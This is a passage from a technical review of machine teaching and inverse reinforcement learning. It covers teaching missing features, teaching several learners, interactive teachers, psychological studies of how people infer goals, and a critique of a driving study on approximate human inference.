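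More demonstrations can reduce ε but not ρ. Once the learner matches the teacher well in everything it perceives, only teaching a missing feature can improve the guarantee much. If the missing features have no weight, ρ is zero and demonstrations are enough. For example, the delivery robot takes its two-step detour around the mud. A learner that doesn't perceive mud could match the step count by going straight through and wasting two steps elsewhere, incurring a penalty of 3. Showing it the detour again wouldn't correct this.

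A learner might at least notice that something is missing. Haug and colleagues prove that whenever ρ is above zero, the teacher's optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward function the learner can express. But their proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary, and in a finite grid this set has corners, so the result can fail there. For example, if the mud lies away from the shortest route, the robot's path looks optimal to a learner who knows only about steps.

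Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, teaches features from a fixed list, since a teacher who could teach any feature would teach w\* itself, which amounts to stating the reward function. In each round, the teacher adds the feature that lowers the risk ρ the most, and the learner trains again to match the teacher's feature counts. A learner who knows only about steps would learn about the charging station first, because that lowers the risk to 0.64, while learning about mud lowers it only to 0.74. This choice ignores the surroundings, so it would be wrong in a muddy building without a charging station.

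In 100 random 20-by-20 grids with 70 teachable features, TRGREEDY did clearly better than teaching features at random. It did nearly as well as a method that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature. That method takes far longer and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. The bound was loose, though, and learners often did well despite a high teaching risk.

### Learners whose actions have different effects

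In class teaching, several learners share a reward function but may differ in what their actions do. In *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Melo and Lopes (2021) give two learners the task from the previous section. In state 1, action *b* leads to state 3, where the learner collects a reward of 1 forever. Action *a* leads to state 2, from which the learner can go on to state 5, where it collects 2 forever, or to state 4, which gives no reward. Learner A's actions always work. For learner B, action *a* works in state 1 only with probability *p*, and if it fails, B stays in state 1 and can try again.

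From state 1, the options are worth:

- γ/(1 − γ) for going to state 3
- 2γ²/(1 − γ) for A if it heads for state 5
- 2γ²p / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))] for B if it keeps trying to reach state 5

With γ = 0.9, A should choose *a* because A's route to state 5 is worth 16.2, while state 3 is worth 9. B should also choose *a* if *p* is greater than (1 − γ)/γ = 1/9. If *p* is 0.5, choosing *a* is worth 14.7 to B, and the same two demonstrations (*a* in state 1, then the move from state 2 to state 5) teach both learners.

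If *p* is 0.1, trying is worth only 8.5 and B should settle for state 3. A now needs to see *a* in state 1 and B needs to see *b*, so either demonstration misleads one of them. Leaving out state 1 doesn't help, because, as before, the learners could then infer equal rewards. No shared set works. (The 2019 version by Lopes and Melo puts the threshold at about 0.14 instead of 0.11, because it omits the discount for the step to state 3.)

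Two learners with different optimal policies can share a demonstration set if the states where their best actions agree reveal enough about the reward. Melo and Lopes's conclusion that the learners must have the same optimal policy is therefore too strong. Suppose learners A and B need to find out that square G is better than square H. The same action takes both of them from H to G, but to stay at G, A has to press left and B has to press right. Showing the move from H to G teaches both learners which square is better, and each can work out how to stay there. Lopes and Melo had themselves constructed a similar pair of learners to show that one demonstration can produce two policies. In the five-state example with *p* = 0.1, the states where the learners' best actions agree don't reveal enough about the reward.

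When a shared set isn't enough, Melo and Lopes's SplitTeach algorithm shows the whole class the examples that the individual lessons have in common and gives each learner the rest separately. On random tasks with two learners, separate lessons needed as many examples as there were states, while SplitTeach needed 70% as many. The learners lost no reward with either method. Their other algorithm, JointTeach, searches for the single lesson with the smallest total squared loss. This lesson needed half as many examples as there were states, but the learners lost 2.0 in value on average, compared with more than 4 when the lesson suited only one of them.

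The conflict arises because each learner interprets the demonstration as if the demonstrator had the learner's own abilities. An observer who knows what each demonstrator can do may even benefit from differences in ability. Suppose one robot always succeeds with action *a* and another succeeds 10% of the time. The reliable robot heads for state 5, so the reward there must be at least 1.11 times the reward in state 3. The unreliable robot chooses state 3, so the ratio can be at most 2.11. Together, these choices place the ratio between 1.11 and 2.11, and its true value is 2. But someone who thinks that the unreliable robot always succeeds will conclude from its choice that the ratio is at most 1.11. People therefore need to know a robot's abilities to infer its objective from its behavior.

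Recent theory uses such differences. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on proofs that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity about the reward that remains under a single set. It adds algorithms for choosing the dynamics, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need.

Larian and colleagues extend the teaching algorithm SCOT. Their version, HSCOT, applies SCOT's greedy selection twice, first to environments and then to the examples within them. A simulated learner taught with HSCOT lost no reward in 6-by-6 grids that it hadn't seen during teaching. With the same number of randomly selected examples, the learner lost substantial reward, even though those examples came from slightly more environments on average (for demonstrations, 5.2 compared with HSCOT's 4.3). The choice of environments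 and examples evidently mattered more than the number of environments.

### Checking what the learner has learned

A teacher can also be wrong about how quickly the learner learns. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this error for classification. In its model, the learner keeps a score for every possible rule and multiplies a rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, whenever an example contradicts that rule.

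Mistakes about the learner's initial scores do limited harm. If the teacher's estimates are off by up to 20% either way, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the target. Mistakes about η can do much more. Suppose the teacher thinks η is 0.9, so that two examples reduce a wrong rule's score to 1% of its initial value. If η is really 0.5, two examples only reduce it to 25%, and it takes seven to get below 1%. Devidze and colleagues prove that, however small the error in η, there are tasks where the learner still gets at least half of the items wrong. In their experiments, the harm came mainly from the teacher stopping at the wrong time, so they suggest measuring the learner's progress during the lesson.

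Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already designed teachers that do this. Their learner adjusts its weights a little after each demonstration instead of eliminating weights outright. The "omniscient" teacher knows the learner's weights and update rule, and repeats three steps:

1. It reads the learner's current weights.
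2. It calculates how each available demonstration would change them and shows the one that brings them closest to the target.
3. The learner adds η × (the demonstration's feature counts − its own expected feature counts) to its weights and computes a new policy.

The number of demonstrations needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable loss of reward. If each demonstration halves the distance to the target weights, ten reduce it about a thousandfold. This guarantee requires that the learner can represent a nearly optimal policy and that some demonstration always pushes the weights almost exactly toward the target. The permitted deviation shrinks with the fourth power of ε, so halving ε divides it by 16. The teacher may have no such demonstration, because it can only show what its own policy does.

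The "black-box" teacher has no access to the learner's weights or update rule. At regular intervals, it has the learner do test runs from every starting state. It then shows the demonstration whose reward differs most from what the learner would earn from the same start. This method has no guarantee.

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested both teachers on a simulated driver that could already avoid cars and stones but had to learn about grass, pedestrians and carpool lanes. The omniscient teacher moved the driver's weights to the target fastest, and the black-box teacher was much faster than random demonstrations. But the black-box teacher needed 200 test drives for every five demonstrations, five on each of 40 roads.

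Adapting to the learner didn't help when the learner couldn't represent the reward. In another test, driving in the carpool lane earned a reward of 1 but brought a penalty of 5 if police were present. The learner's reward function could only add up separate features. The black-box teacher kept showing these roads because the learner did worst on them, but the learner made no progress. Over all the roads, the learner did worse than with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared when the learner could also use squared terms.

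### Teaching with one test run at a time

Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, allow the teacher only one test run per round. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. The teacher picks the road where its estimate of the learner's policy could be most wrong, and the learner drives there.
2. The teacher uses IRL to update its estimate of the learner's weights. It starts from its previous estimate and uses only the new drive, because the learner has changed since the earlier ones.
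3. It shows the demonstration with the highest product of π\*(a | s)/π̂(a | s) over all its steps, where π\* is the teacher's policy and π̂ is its estimate of the learner's. Such a demonstration consists of actions that the teacher would take and the learner probably wouldn't.
4. The learner updates its weights.

They compared five teachers in nearly the same driving simulation, with 16 runs each. The table gives the average number of rounds until the learner's loss of reward fell to each of three levels.

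| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations, no test runs | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Test runs on random roads | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Chosen test runs, learner treated as unchanging | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Full algorithm | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Exact knowledge of the learner's policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Choosing the test roads helped a lot early on but made little difference by the end. The teacher that treated the learner as unchanging did worse than random demonstrations, so a bad estimate of the learner can be worse than none. But the method worked even though the teacher modeled the simulated learner as planning a whole route, when it actually scored actions by looking only one step ahead. SCOT isn't in the comparison because earlier research had found it no better than random demonstrations in this simulation. One possible reason is that SCOT doesn't order its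 demonstrations, which may matter to a learner that takes them one at a time.

Zayanov and colleagues do not settle whether their method always converges. The teacher has to infer the reward of a learner whose policy keeps changing. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study the general form of this problem in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

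### From simulated learners to people

None of these simulations included a person. Narayan does teach people, but still assumes that they learn by IRL. Melo and Lopes consider it unrealistic to assume that a teacher knows how a human learner makes decisions, and they warn that frequent testing may reduce motivation. The logarithmic guarantee doesn't apply to human learners, because nobody can observe a person's reward weights, and few people would complete 200 test drives.

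The problem of missing features probably also applies to people, although a person doesn't match feature counts and may ask why the robot took the long way around. Haug and colleagues assume that the teacher knows which features the learner lacks. A robot would have to find this out, for example by asking people to predict its route past a patch of mud.

Zayanov and colleagues' method requires one prediction per round from the learner, which seems reasonable to expect of a person. Their simulated learner always acted on its current weights, so its mistakes were evidence of what those weights were. But a person who predicts the wrong route may misunderstand the robot's objective, or may understand it and plan the route badly.

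## How people infer goals from actions and from deliberate teaching

The simulated learners described so far infer a reward function from behavior because researchers programmed them to. Psychologists have good evidence that people do something similar, at least when the behavior is simple. They have also found that people draw different conclusions from the same example when they think somebody chose it to teach them. This matters for a robot that chooses its demonstrations, because the people watching may know that it chose them.

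### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that an observer assumes an agent plans more or less rationally, and works out which goal would have made its actions likely:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the observer's prior belief about the agent's goal. The term before it comes from a Markov decision process that penalizes every step until the agent reaches its goal. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q-value), so it usually picks the best one but sometimes errs, and it errs less often when β is larger. If β is very large, a single action that is suboptimal for a goal rules that goal out, as in the merging example.

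In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through mazes with three possible goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the dot's way, and in some mazes it had a gap. The animation stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. In some trials, the dot went around the wall although it could have gone through the gap. Its latest steps led equally well to A and to B, but people rated A nearly twice as likely, since a dot heading for B would have used the gap. They were comparing the dot's route with a counterfactual, a route it could have taken but didn't.

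In the second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete routes by the same agent and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. This third task is the closest to what a robot's owner has to do. The table gives the correlation between people's average ratings and the predictions of four models of the observer.

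| What the observer assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the agent last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule in the last row uses only the agent's latest move, yet it does almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments, so a correlation of 0.97 alone is weak evidence for inverse planning. Better evidence comes from the trials with the gap, where the simple rule failed, and from the third experiment. In that experiment, people who saw an agent pass through the same out-of-the-way square from several starting points came to expect it to do so again.

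Inferring an agent's reward function means working out how much each thing matters to it, as well as where it is going. The naive utility calculus, which Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues set out in 2016, covers both. It holds that people assume agents choose whatever gives them the greatest reward minus cost, given the agents' beliefs. Liu and Spelke (2017) report that children reason about other people this way by the age of five, but consider how the ability begins in infancy an open question. Someone who reasons this way can find bounds on the weights in a robot's reward function, as the delivery robot's observer did.

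### Two observers, one example

Someone who sees the delivery robot go around a patch of mud may think it is just making a delivery, or they may think the robot or its designer chose this trip to teach them something. SCOT chooses its examples to teach, but it assumes an observer who ignores that intent and uses only the constraints that the actions supply.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model an observer who takes the choice into account. Their teacher and learner each reason about the other:

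P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here *h* is what the teacher wants to convey and *d* is an example. The teacher favors examples that lead the learner to believe *h*, and α sets how strong this preference is. The learner favors values of *h* that would have led a teacher to choose this example. One solves the two equations by starting with random examples and applying the equations in turn until the probabilities stop changing.

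Suppose an observer of the delivery robot thinks the penalty for mud is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5 steps. The robot can appear on two maps, each with one patch of mud in the way. Avoiding the mud takes two extra steps on the first map and four on the second. The observer sees the robot avoid the mud on the first map.

If the observer thinks the map came up by chance, this example rules out only a penalty of 1. A robot with a penalty of either 3 or 5 would have avoided the mud, so those two values now each have a probability of 1/2.

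An observer who thinks the robot chose the map will also consider what it could have shown instead:

- With a penalty of 5, the robot would avoid the mud on the second map too, and that would have settled the matter. The first map leads an observer to the truth with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1. If α is 1, the robot picks the first map with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.
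- With a penalty of 3, the robot would go through the mud on the second map, and so would a robot with a penalty of 1. Both maps lead an observer to the truth with probability 1/2, so the robot picks the first map half the time.

A penalty of 3 now has a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5, and a penalty of 5 has 2/5. Further rounds of the same reasoning move these to 2/3 and 1/3, where they stay. If the observer thinks the robot always picks its best example, the probability of a penalty of 5 falls to zero.

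The observer who thinks the first map came up by chance has no idea whether the robot will go around the mud on the second map, while the one who suspects teaching gives two-to-one odds that it will drive through. If the penalty is really 5 and the first map came up by chance, suspecting teaching has made the second observer's prediction worse.

### Do people take the teacher into account?

Shafto and colleagues tested this with 73 students in a game where a learner has to find a hidden rectangle from a few points, each marked as inside or outside it. Students who played the teacher put most of their inside points in the corners (87%, after adjusting for area). Learners who saw two inside points that they believed a teacher had chosen tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

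Goldman and Kearns's teacher needs six points to teach a rectangle, because the points have to work for any learner whose guess is consistent with them. A learner who expects a helpful teacher needs only two points, in opposite corners, because a teacher with a larger rectangle in mind would have placed them farther apart.

The students did not always reason this way. When one point was inside the rectangle and the other outside, students who had already played the teacher tended to draw the rectangle with the inside point near a corner, as the model predicts. Those who had not taught did the opposite. People who watch a robot have usually never had to choose demonstrations for one, so they may reason like the students who had not taught.

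A second experiment isolated the effect of believing that a teacher chose the examples. Eighty-four people saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. Earlier participants had chosen some of the sets of three to teach the category, and the researchers had drawn the others at random. For each kind of set, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the lines and others that the lines were random. People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths, whether or not a teacher had actually chosen them.

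### Showing and doing

People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, apply the teaching model to reward functions. When merely doing a task, a person picks actions by their Q-values. When showing it, the person picks a trajectory *j* for what an observer would conclude about the reward function *R*:

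P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

The observer in this formula thinks that the demonstrator is only doing the task, so the reasoning stops after one round.

In one experiment, 58 people moved a dot across a grid to a goal. Each of three tile colors was either safe or lost the player two points, and the participants knew which colors were safe. Half of them played only for points. The others also knew that a partner would watch them and then play on a different grid. People with a partner visited more of the safe colors and stayed on colored tiles when they could have used white ones. They also returned to squares they had already visited, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 times for the others. Moving back and forth over an orange tile does not bring the dot closer to the goal, but it shows that orange is safe. These extra moves did not lose points, and the two groups earned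 about the same number.

In another experiment, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals. Reaching a goal was enough to reveal which one it was, but people who were showing the goal still took the less ambiguous route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just doing the task.

An ordinary IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, recovered the rewards of the tiles more accurately from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, then gave all 464 demonstrations to human observers, who judged which colors were safe. They told only some of the observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate. The odds of a correct judgment were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator was showing, and about 1.14 times as high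 when the observer had been told of the intention to communicate. An observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second.

Better demonstrations therefore helped much more than announcing that they were meant to teach. The measured effect of the announcement may be too low, since observers who weren't told they were being taught may have guessed it anyway. The result is reassuring for robots because well-chosen examples help even people who don't realize that anyone chose them.

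There is a difference, though, between what these people did and what SCOT does. SCOT selects among optimal trips, while people who are showing also change how they act. If detours had a cost, a robot that copied them would be demonstrating behavior that it doesn't normally produce. (Planners for legible motion accept this cost, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes one that estimates what goal an observer would infer from the robot's actions.)

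### A learner that expects a teacher

Brown and Niekum built the same expectation into an algorithm, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). Standard Bayesian IRL scores a candidate reward function *R* by how close to optimal the demonstrations *D* would be under it. BIO-IRL also scores how informative they would be:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ × gap(D, R)) × ∏ P(a | s, R)

The product covers every demonstrated state and action and is the standard score. The gap compares *D* with what a good teacher of *R* would have shown, and the algorithm computes it in four steps:

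1. Find the optimal policy for *R* and the constraints that define its equivalence class.
2. Run SCOT to choose demonstrations that teach *R*, and keep as many of them as there are in *D*.
3. Score both sets by how closely their constraints match those of the equivalence class, using the angles between them.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two scores.

The constant λ is the learner's confidence that the demonstrations came from a teacher. If it is zero, BIO-IRL becomes standard Bayesian IRL.

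Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a row of orange, white and black states and a single demonstration. Several policies are consistent with the demonstration, and standard Bayesian IRL gives the same likelihood to every reward function that leads to one of them. BIO-IRL favors the rewards under which orange and black are equally good and both are better than white. If the demonstrator had preferred black to both other colors, the most informative demonstration would have run from the left end of the row to the right end. The learner saw a different demonstration, so this preference becomes less likely.

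Suppose the learner knows that steps carry a penalty, considers only the constraints on mud, and sees the delivery robot avoid the mud on the first map. If the mud penalty is 3, the equivalence class has two constraints, m ≥ 2s and m ≤ 4s. Any single demonstration supplies one of them, so the gap is zero. If the mud penalty is 5, the class has only one constraint, m ≥ 4s, which the second map would have supplied exactly. The first map supplies m ≥ 2s, which is about 12.5 degrees away, so the gap is 0.07. With λ = 10, the likelihood of a penalty of 5 is multiplied by exp(−0.7), or about 0.5. The learner therefore considers a penalty of 3 twice as likely as 5, as the observer who suspected teaching did.

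Because step 4 takes the absolute difference, the demonstrations count against *R* even if they teach it better than SCOT's own first choices do. They can teach it better because greedy selection doesn't always find the best set.

In a simulated task of placing a ball into one of four bins, BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations than standard Bayesian IRL across 50 random reward functions. SCOT chose the demonstrations, however, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was exactly right. The test shows how much a learner can gain from a correct assumption, but a person's assumption about a robot could easily be wrong.

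### From three goals to many weights

All of the human experiments used small problems. Baker and colleagues' participants chose among three marked goals, or between two routes. The people who watched the colored tiles had eight possible reward functions to consider, because each of three colors was either safe or not. A robot with ten features, each with three possible weights, would have 59,049 possible reward functions. People can't compare that many one by one, and they may instead use shortcuts that happen to give the right answer in a simple maze.

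Neither Baker and colleagues nor Shafto and colleagues claim that people carry out these calculations. Their models describe the conclusions that a rational observer would reach, and people might reach the same conclusions in some other way. This is a reasonable position for a psychologist, but it is less help to someone designing a robot's lessons, who needs to know what people will conclude when the shortcut and the calculation disagree. The correlations also come from averaged ratings, which can follow a model closely even if few individuals do. (Later studies of robots, which a following section covers, found that some people copy similar cases instead of inferring a reward.)

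Choosing the prior is also difficult. In Baker and colleagues' first two experiments, the model with a changeable goal fitted best, while in the third, the model with a stop on the way did. Baker and colleagues suggest that people work out which kind of goal suits the behavior they are seeing, and in each experiment the best-fitting model also best explained the agents' paths. However, they chose between the models after collecting the data, whereas a robot has to choose its examples before it knows how people will interpret them.

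Recent work uses more realistic tasks than dots moving in mazes. In a preregistered experiment in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), people watched an agent's first action on a set of blocks and inferred which of two structures it meant to build. In a second experiment, people inferred from the blocks whether the agent had used one hand or two, and the paper's model closely matched their judgments. Both experiments gave people only two answers to choose from, and neither required them to weigh one feature against another.

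Inverse planning also requires the observer to believe that the agent has a goal. Baker and colleagues told their participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, but people watching a robot may not assume that it has a goal. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) collected people's inferences about robots at three stages of learning. Many people named a goal, such as pushing a box quickly, but some concluded that the robot had none. These robots were still learning, so people may be more likely to see a goal in a robot that already behaves optimally.

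## Models of imperfect human inference, and the need to show every kind of behavior

Even a person who is sure that a robot has a goal may not reason about that goal precisely. SCOT and the volume method assume an observer who rejects any weights under which the robot's route would have been even slightly worse than the best one. Huang and colleagues doubted that people can do this. A computer can work out the best route for any weights and compare it exactly with the observed route, but a passenger sees the traffic only roughly and often can't tell the best route from one that is nearly as good. In their 2017 driving study, they defined several models of an observer who makes such mistakes, used each model to choose scenes, and tested how much people learned from those scenes.

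### Exact and approximate observers

Let ξ be the route that the observer sees, and ξ_w the best route in the same scene for a car with weights *w*. As before, μ(ξ) stands for the feature counts of a route. An exact observer uses the all-or-nothing likelihood from the first section:

P(ξ | w) = 1 if w · μ(ξ) ≥ w · μ(ξ′) for every possible route ξ′, and 0 otherwise

If all the candidate weights were equally likely at the start, the ones that survive are still equally likely afterwards.

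An approximate observer asks only how far the route is from ξ_w, the route to expect from a car with those weights. Huang and colleagues considered two ways in which this distance could change a person's beliefs:

- **Hard elimination:** P(ξ | w) ∝ 1 if dist(ξ_w, ξ) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise
- **Gradual down-weighting:** P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(−λ × dist(ξ_w, ξ))

The tolerance τ sets how large a mismatch the observer overlooks, and λ sets how fast a mismatch lowers the observer's belief. There are also three ways to measure the distance:

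- **Reward distance** is w · μ(ξ_w) − w · μ(ξ), the reward that a car with weights *w* would have given up by taking the route ξ.
- **Euclidean distance** is the average gap between the car's positions at the same moments on the two routes.
- **Strategy distance** is zero if the two routes are of the same kind (both merge ahead of the other car, for example) and infinite if they aren't.

Two rules and three distances make six combinations but only five different models, because a distance that is either zero or infinite has the same effect under both rules. The exact observer is the special case of hard elimination with reward distance and τ = 0.

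The merging car from the first section shows how the distances differ. Its reward was −(*c* × closeness + *d* × delay). Cutting in close ahead gave a closeness of 4 and a delay of 1, and going behind gave a closeness of 1 and a delay of 3. Suppose a third route merges ahead with a wider gap, for a closeness of 3 and a delay of 1.5. Suppose also that the close route ahead is, on average, 2 meters from this third route and 20 meters from the route behind. The passenger sees the car take the close route ahead.

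| Candidate weights | Best route under them | Reward distance | Euclidean distance | Same strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1, d = 5 | Close ahead | 0 | 0 m | Yes |
| c = 1, d = 1.6 | Ahead with a wider gap | 0.2 | 2 m | Yes |
| c = 1, d = 1 | Behind | 1 | 20 m | No |
| c = 0.1, d = 0.1 | Behind | 0.1 | 20 m | No |

An exact observer keeps only the first candidate. Under hard elimination, an observer who judges by strategy, or by position with a tolerance of 5 meters, keeps the first two. One who judges by reward with a tolerance of 0.15 keeps the first and the last. This is odd because the last two candidates describe cars that drive identically and differ only in the scale of their weights. Unlike the other two distances, reward distance depends on this scale unless the designer fixes it.

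### The link to maximum-entropy IRL

Gradual down-weighting by reward is closely related to maximum-entropy IRL, a standard algorithm from 2008. That algorithm assumes a noisy demonstrator, who takes better routes more often but not always:

P(ξ | w) = exp(λ w · μ(ξ)) / Σ exp(λ w · μ(ξ′))

The sum runs over all possible routes ξ′. Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(λ w · μ(ξ_w)), the term for the best route, changes nothing and gives

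P(ξ | w) = exp(−λ × dist(ξ_w, ξ)) / Σ exp(−λ × dist(ξ_w, ξ′))

with reward distance throughout. The top line is now exactly the rule for gradual down-weighting. A learner who thinks that the driver makes mistakes therefore reaches the same beliefs as one who knows that the driver is perfect but can't judge routes precisely.

The equivalence requires the sum in the denominator, which differs from one candidate to the next. Huang and colleagues left it out because they got very similar results with and without it. In the merging example with λ = 1, however, the passenger favors d = 5 over d = 1.6 by 2.5 to 1 with the denominator and by only 1.2 to 1 without it. The odds differ because all three routes are almost equally good for a car with d = 1.6, so a noisy one could easily have taken another.

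All of these models score a whole route at once. Huang (2019) gives a reason for this in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a doctoral thesis that extends the driving study. Methods that score each action separately favor routes that happen to offer fewer choices.

### Choosing scenes for an approximate observer

After the designer chooses a learner model, the algorithm selects scenes greedily. For every scene, it calculates what the observer would believe after watching the car drive there, and it picks the scene that gives the true weights the highest probability. It repeats this with the updated beliefs until it has picked ten scenes or no scene would raise the probability.

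Huang and colleagues describe this procedure as near-optimal for hard elimination when all candidates start equally likely. If *m* candidates remain, the true weights have probability 1/*m*, so the scene that raises this probability most eliminates the most rivals. A scene can't eliminate more rivals if shown later, since it always rules out the same ones and some may already be gone. The number of rivals eliminated therefore has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection on a fixed budget applies.

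The 2017 paper claims that the probability of the true weights has diminishing returns, which is a mistake. Suppose the true weights have three rivals, and scene A rules out two of them while scene B rules out the third. Showing B first raises the probability of the true weights from 1/4 to 1/3, but showing B after A raises it from 1/2 to 1. Huang's thesis corrects the argument by counting eliminated candidates, but the guarantee is then as weak as it was for the volume method. If the best ten scenes would leave only the true weights out of 1,000 candidates, greedy selection could still leave 368, giving the true weights a probability of about 0.3%. The argument gives no guarantee for gradual down-weighting, because that method never eliminates any candidates.

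Huang and colleagues also had to set τ and λ, which they didn't measure in people. They tried powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000 and kept the value that led to the largest number of different examples, provided that the examples after the first raised the probability of the true weights by at least 0.1. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but probably need more than one or two.

### The driving scenes

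The study's 21,216 scenes all take place on a three-lane highway with one other car. The robot car starts in the middle lane and has to either merge right or drive forward. The scenes differ in this goal and in the other car's lane, distance and speed, and they fall into four classes with two strategies each.

| Class of scene | Number of scenes | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Merging (the other car is in the right lane, where the robot car must go) | 3,536 | Merge ahead or merge behind |
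| Braking (the other car is in front) | 1,768 | Stay behind or pass |
| Tailgating (the other car is close behind) | 1,768 | Speed up or change lanes |
| No interaction needed | 14,144 | Merge right or drive forward |

The reward has five features, all with negative weights: closeness to the other car (−64), squared acceleration (−0.1), squared deviation from the starting speed (−1), turning (−0.1) and distance from the goal (−0.5). The −64 isn't comparable to the other weights because the researchers rescaled only the other four features. They describe the car as not overly cautious about other cars, despite that large weight.

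The observer's candidates were 1,000 randomly drawn sets of weights. The researchers first computed the best route for every candidate in every scene, about 21 million routes. After that, choosing a sequence of scenes took less than a minute for each model.

Before involving people, Huang and colleagues tested each sequence on simulated learners. The exact-inference model chose a single scene, where the best route under every rival objective differed at least slightly from the car's, so an exact observer could eliminate all the rivals at once. A simulated exact learner did equally well with every sequence, even a random one, but the approximate learners got very little from random scenes. Sequences chosen by assuming Euclidean distance worked best across the different kinds of simulated learner.

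### What people learned

The researchers recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into six groups, one for exact inference and one for each of the five approximate models. At the end, they asked participants to name the car's two possible goals and removed the 30 who answered incorrectly. This left 161, or about 27 per group.

After watching the training scenes one at a time, participants took the multiple-choice test described in the first section. It had six scenes, one for each strategy in the three interactive classes, and the four routes to choose from always included two for each strategy. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer scored the confidence rating, and a wrong answer scored minus the rating. Someone who guessed at random with a confidence of 4 would average −2, so a score of zero is well above chance.

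Among the approximate models, the groups shown scenes chosen using Euclidean distance scored highest, and those shown scenes chosen using reward distance scored lowest (p = 0.07). Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep a candidate objective in mind when its best route looks like the one they saw, and that the amount of reward at stake matters less to them. The evidence for this difference is weak, and the printed test has 163 residual degrees of freedom, which is impossible with one score for each of 161 people. The analysis may have counted the strategy group twice, once under each rule. Hard elimination did very slightly better than gradual down-weighting, but the difference was not significant.

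The best model combined Euclidean distance with hard elimination. Its group scored significantly higher than the exact-inference group (p = 0.025), and Huang and colleagues present this as support for their main hypothesis, that a teacher should allow for approximate inference. However, they hadn't chosen this model in advance. They picked the best of five and then tested it on the same data, so some of its lead is probably luck. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by five, which gives 0.125. Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference.

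The exact-inference group also saw only one scene, while the other groups saw more. The researchers found almost no correlation between the number of scenes and performance (r = 0.03), so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But a single scene can show only one strategy, and that limitation mattered a great deal.

### Comparison with random scenes

Exact inference is a weak baseline because it produced a lesson with only one example. A better baseline is a car that doesn't select examples and lets people watch whatever comes up. Huang and colleagues recruited 33 more people, kept 28, and showed them eight random scenes, the largest number any other group had seen. The group taught with the best model scored higher than the random group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The exact-inference group seemed to do worse than the random group.

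A method that could pick from 21,216 scenes had no clear advantage over showing eight random ones. This is surprising because two thirds of all scenes need no interaction, so eight random scenes include fewer than three informative ones on average.

All 28 people in the random group saw the same eight scenes, so the result also depends on how typical those scenes were. To avoid a lucky or unlucky draw, the researchers generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how well they would teach an exact learner, and used the one in the middle. But the simulated exact learner learned perfectly from that sequence, which suggests that at least half of the 1,000 tied at a perfect score. If so, we can tell little from the ranking about how useful the middle sequence was to people, and it could have been unusually good or bad for teaching them. Using several random sequences might have solved this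 problem, though adding more participants would not have.

### Why one-sided examples mislead

The pattern was clearer in individual test scenes. People did well when they had seen an example of the strategy the car used in the test, but those who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than people who had seen neither. People who had watched the car merge ahead but never behind tended to conclude that it always merges ahead.

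An approximate IRL learner needn't make this mistake. In the merging example, a car that cuts in when the gap is comfortable may brake when the gap is tight, and the same weights explain both. A passenger who had inferred those weights, even roughly, would expect the strategy to depend on the gap. Under the scoring, a passenger with no idea what the car will do might guess with a confidence of 2 and lose about 1 point on average, while one who is sure that it always merges ahead could lose 6 or 7.

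Huang and colleagues turned the pattern into a count of "helpful" examples. If the training scenes show a strategy at least once, the count is the number of times they show it. If they never show it, the count is minus the number of times they show the opposite strategy:

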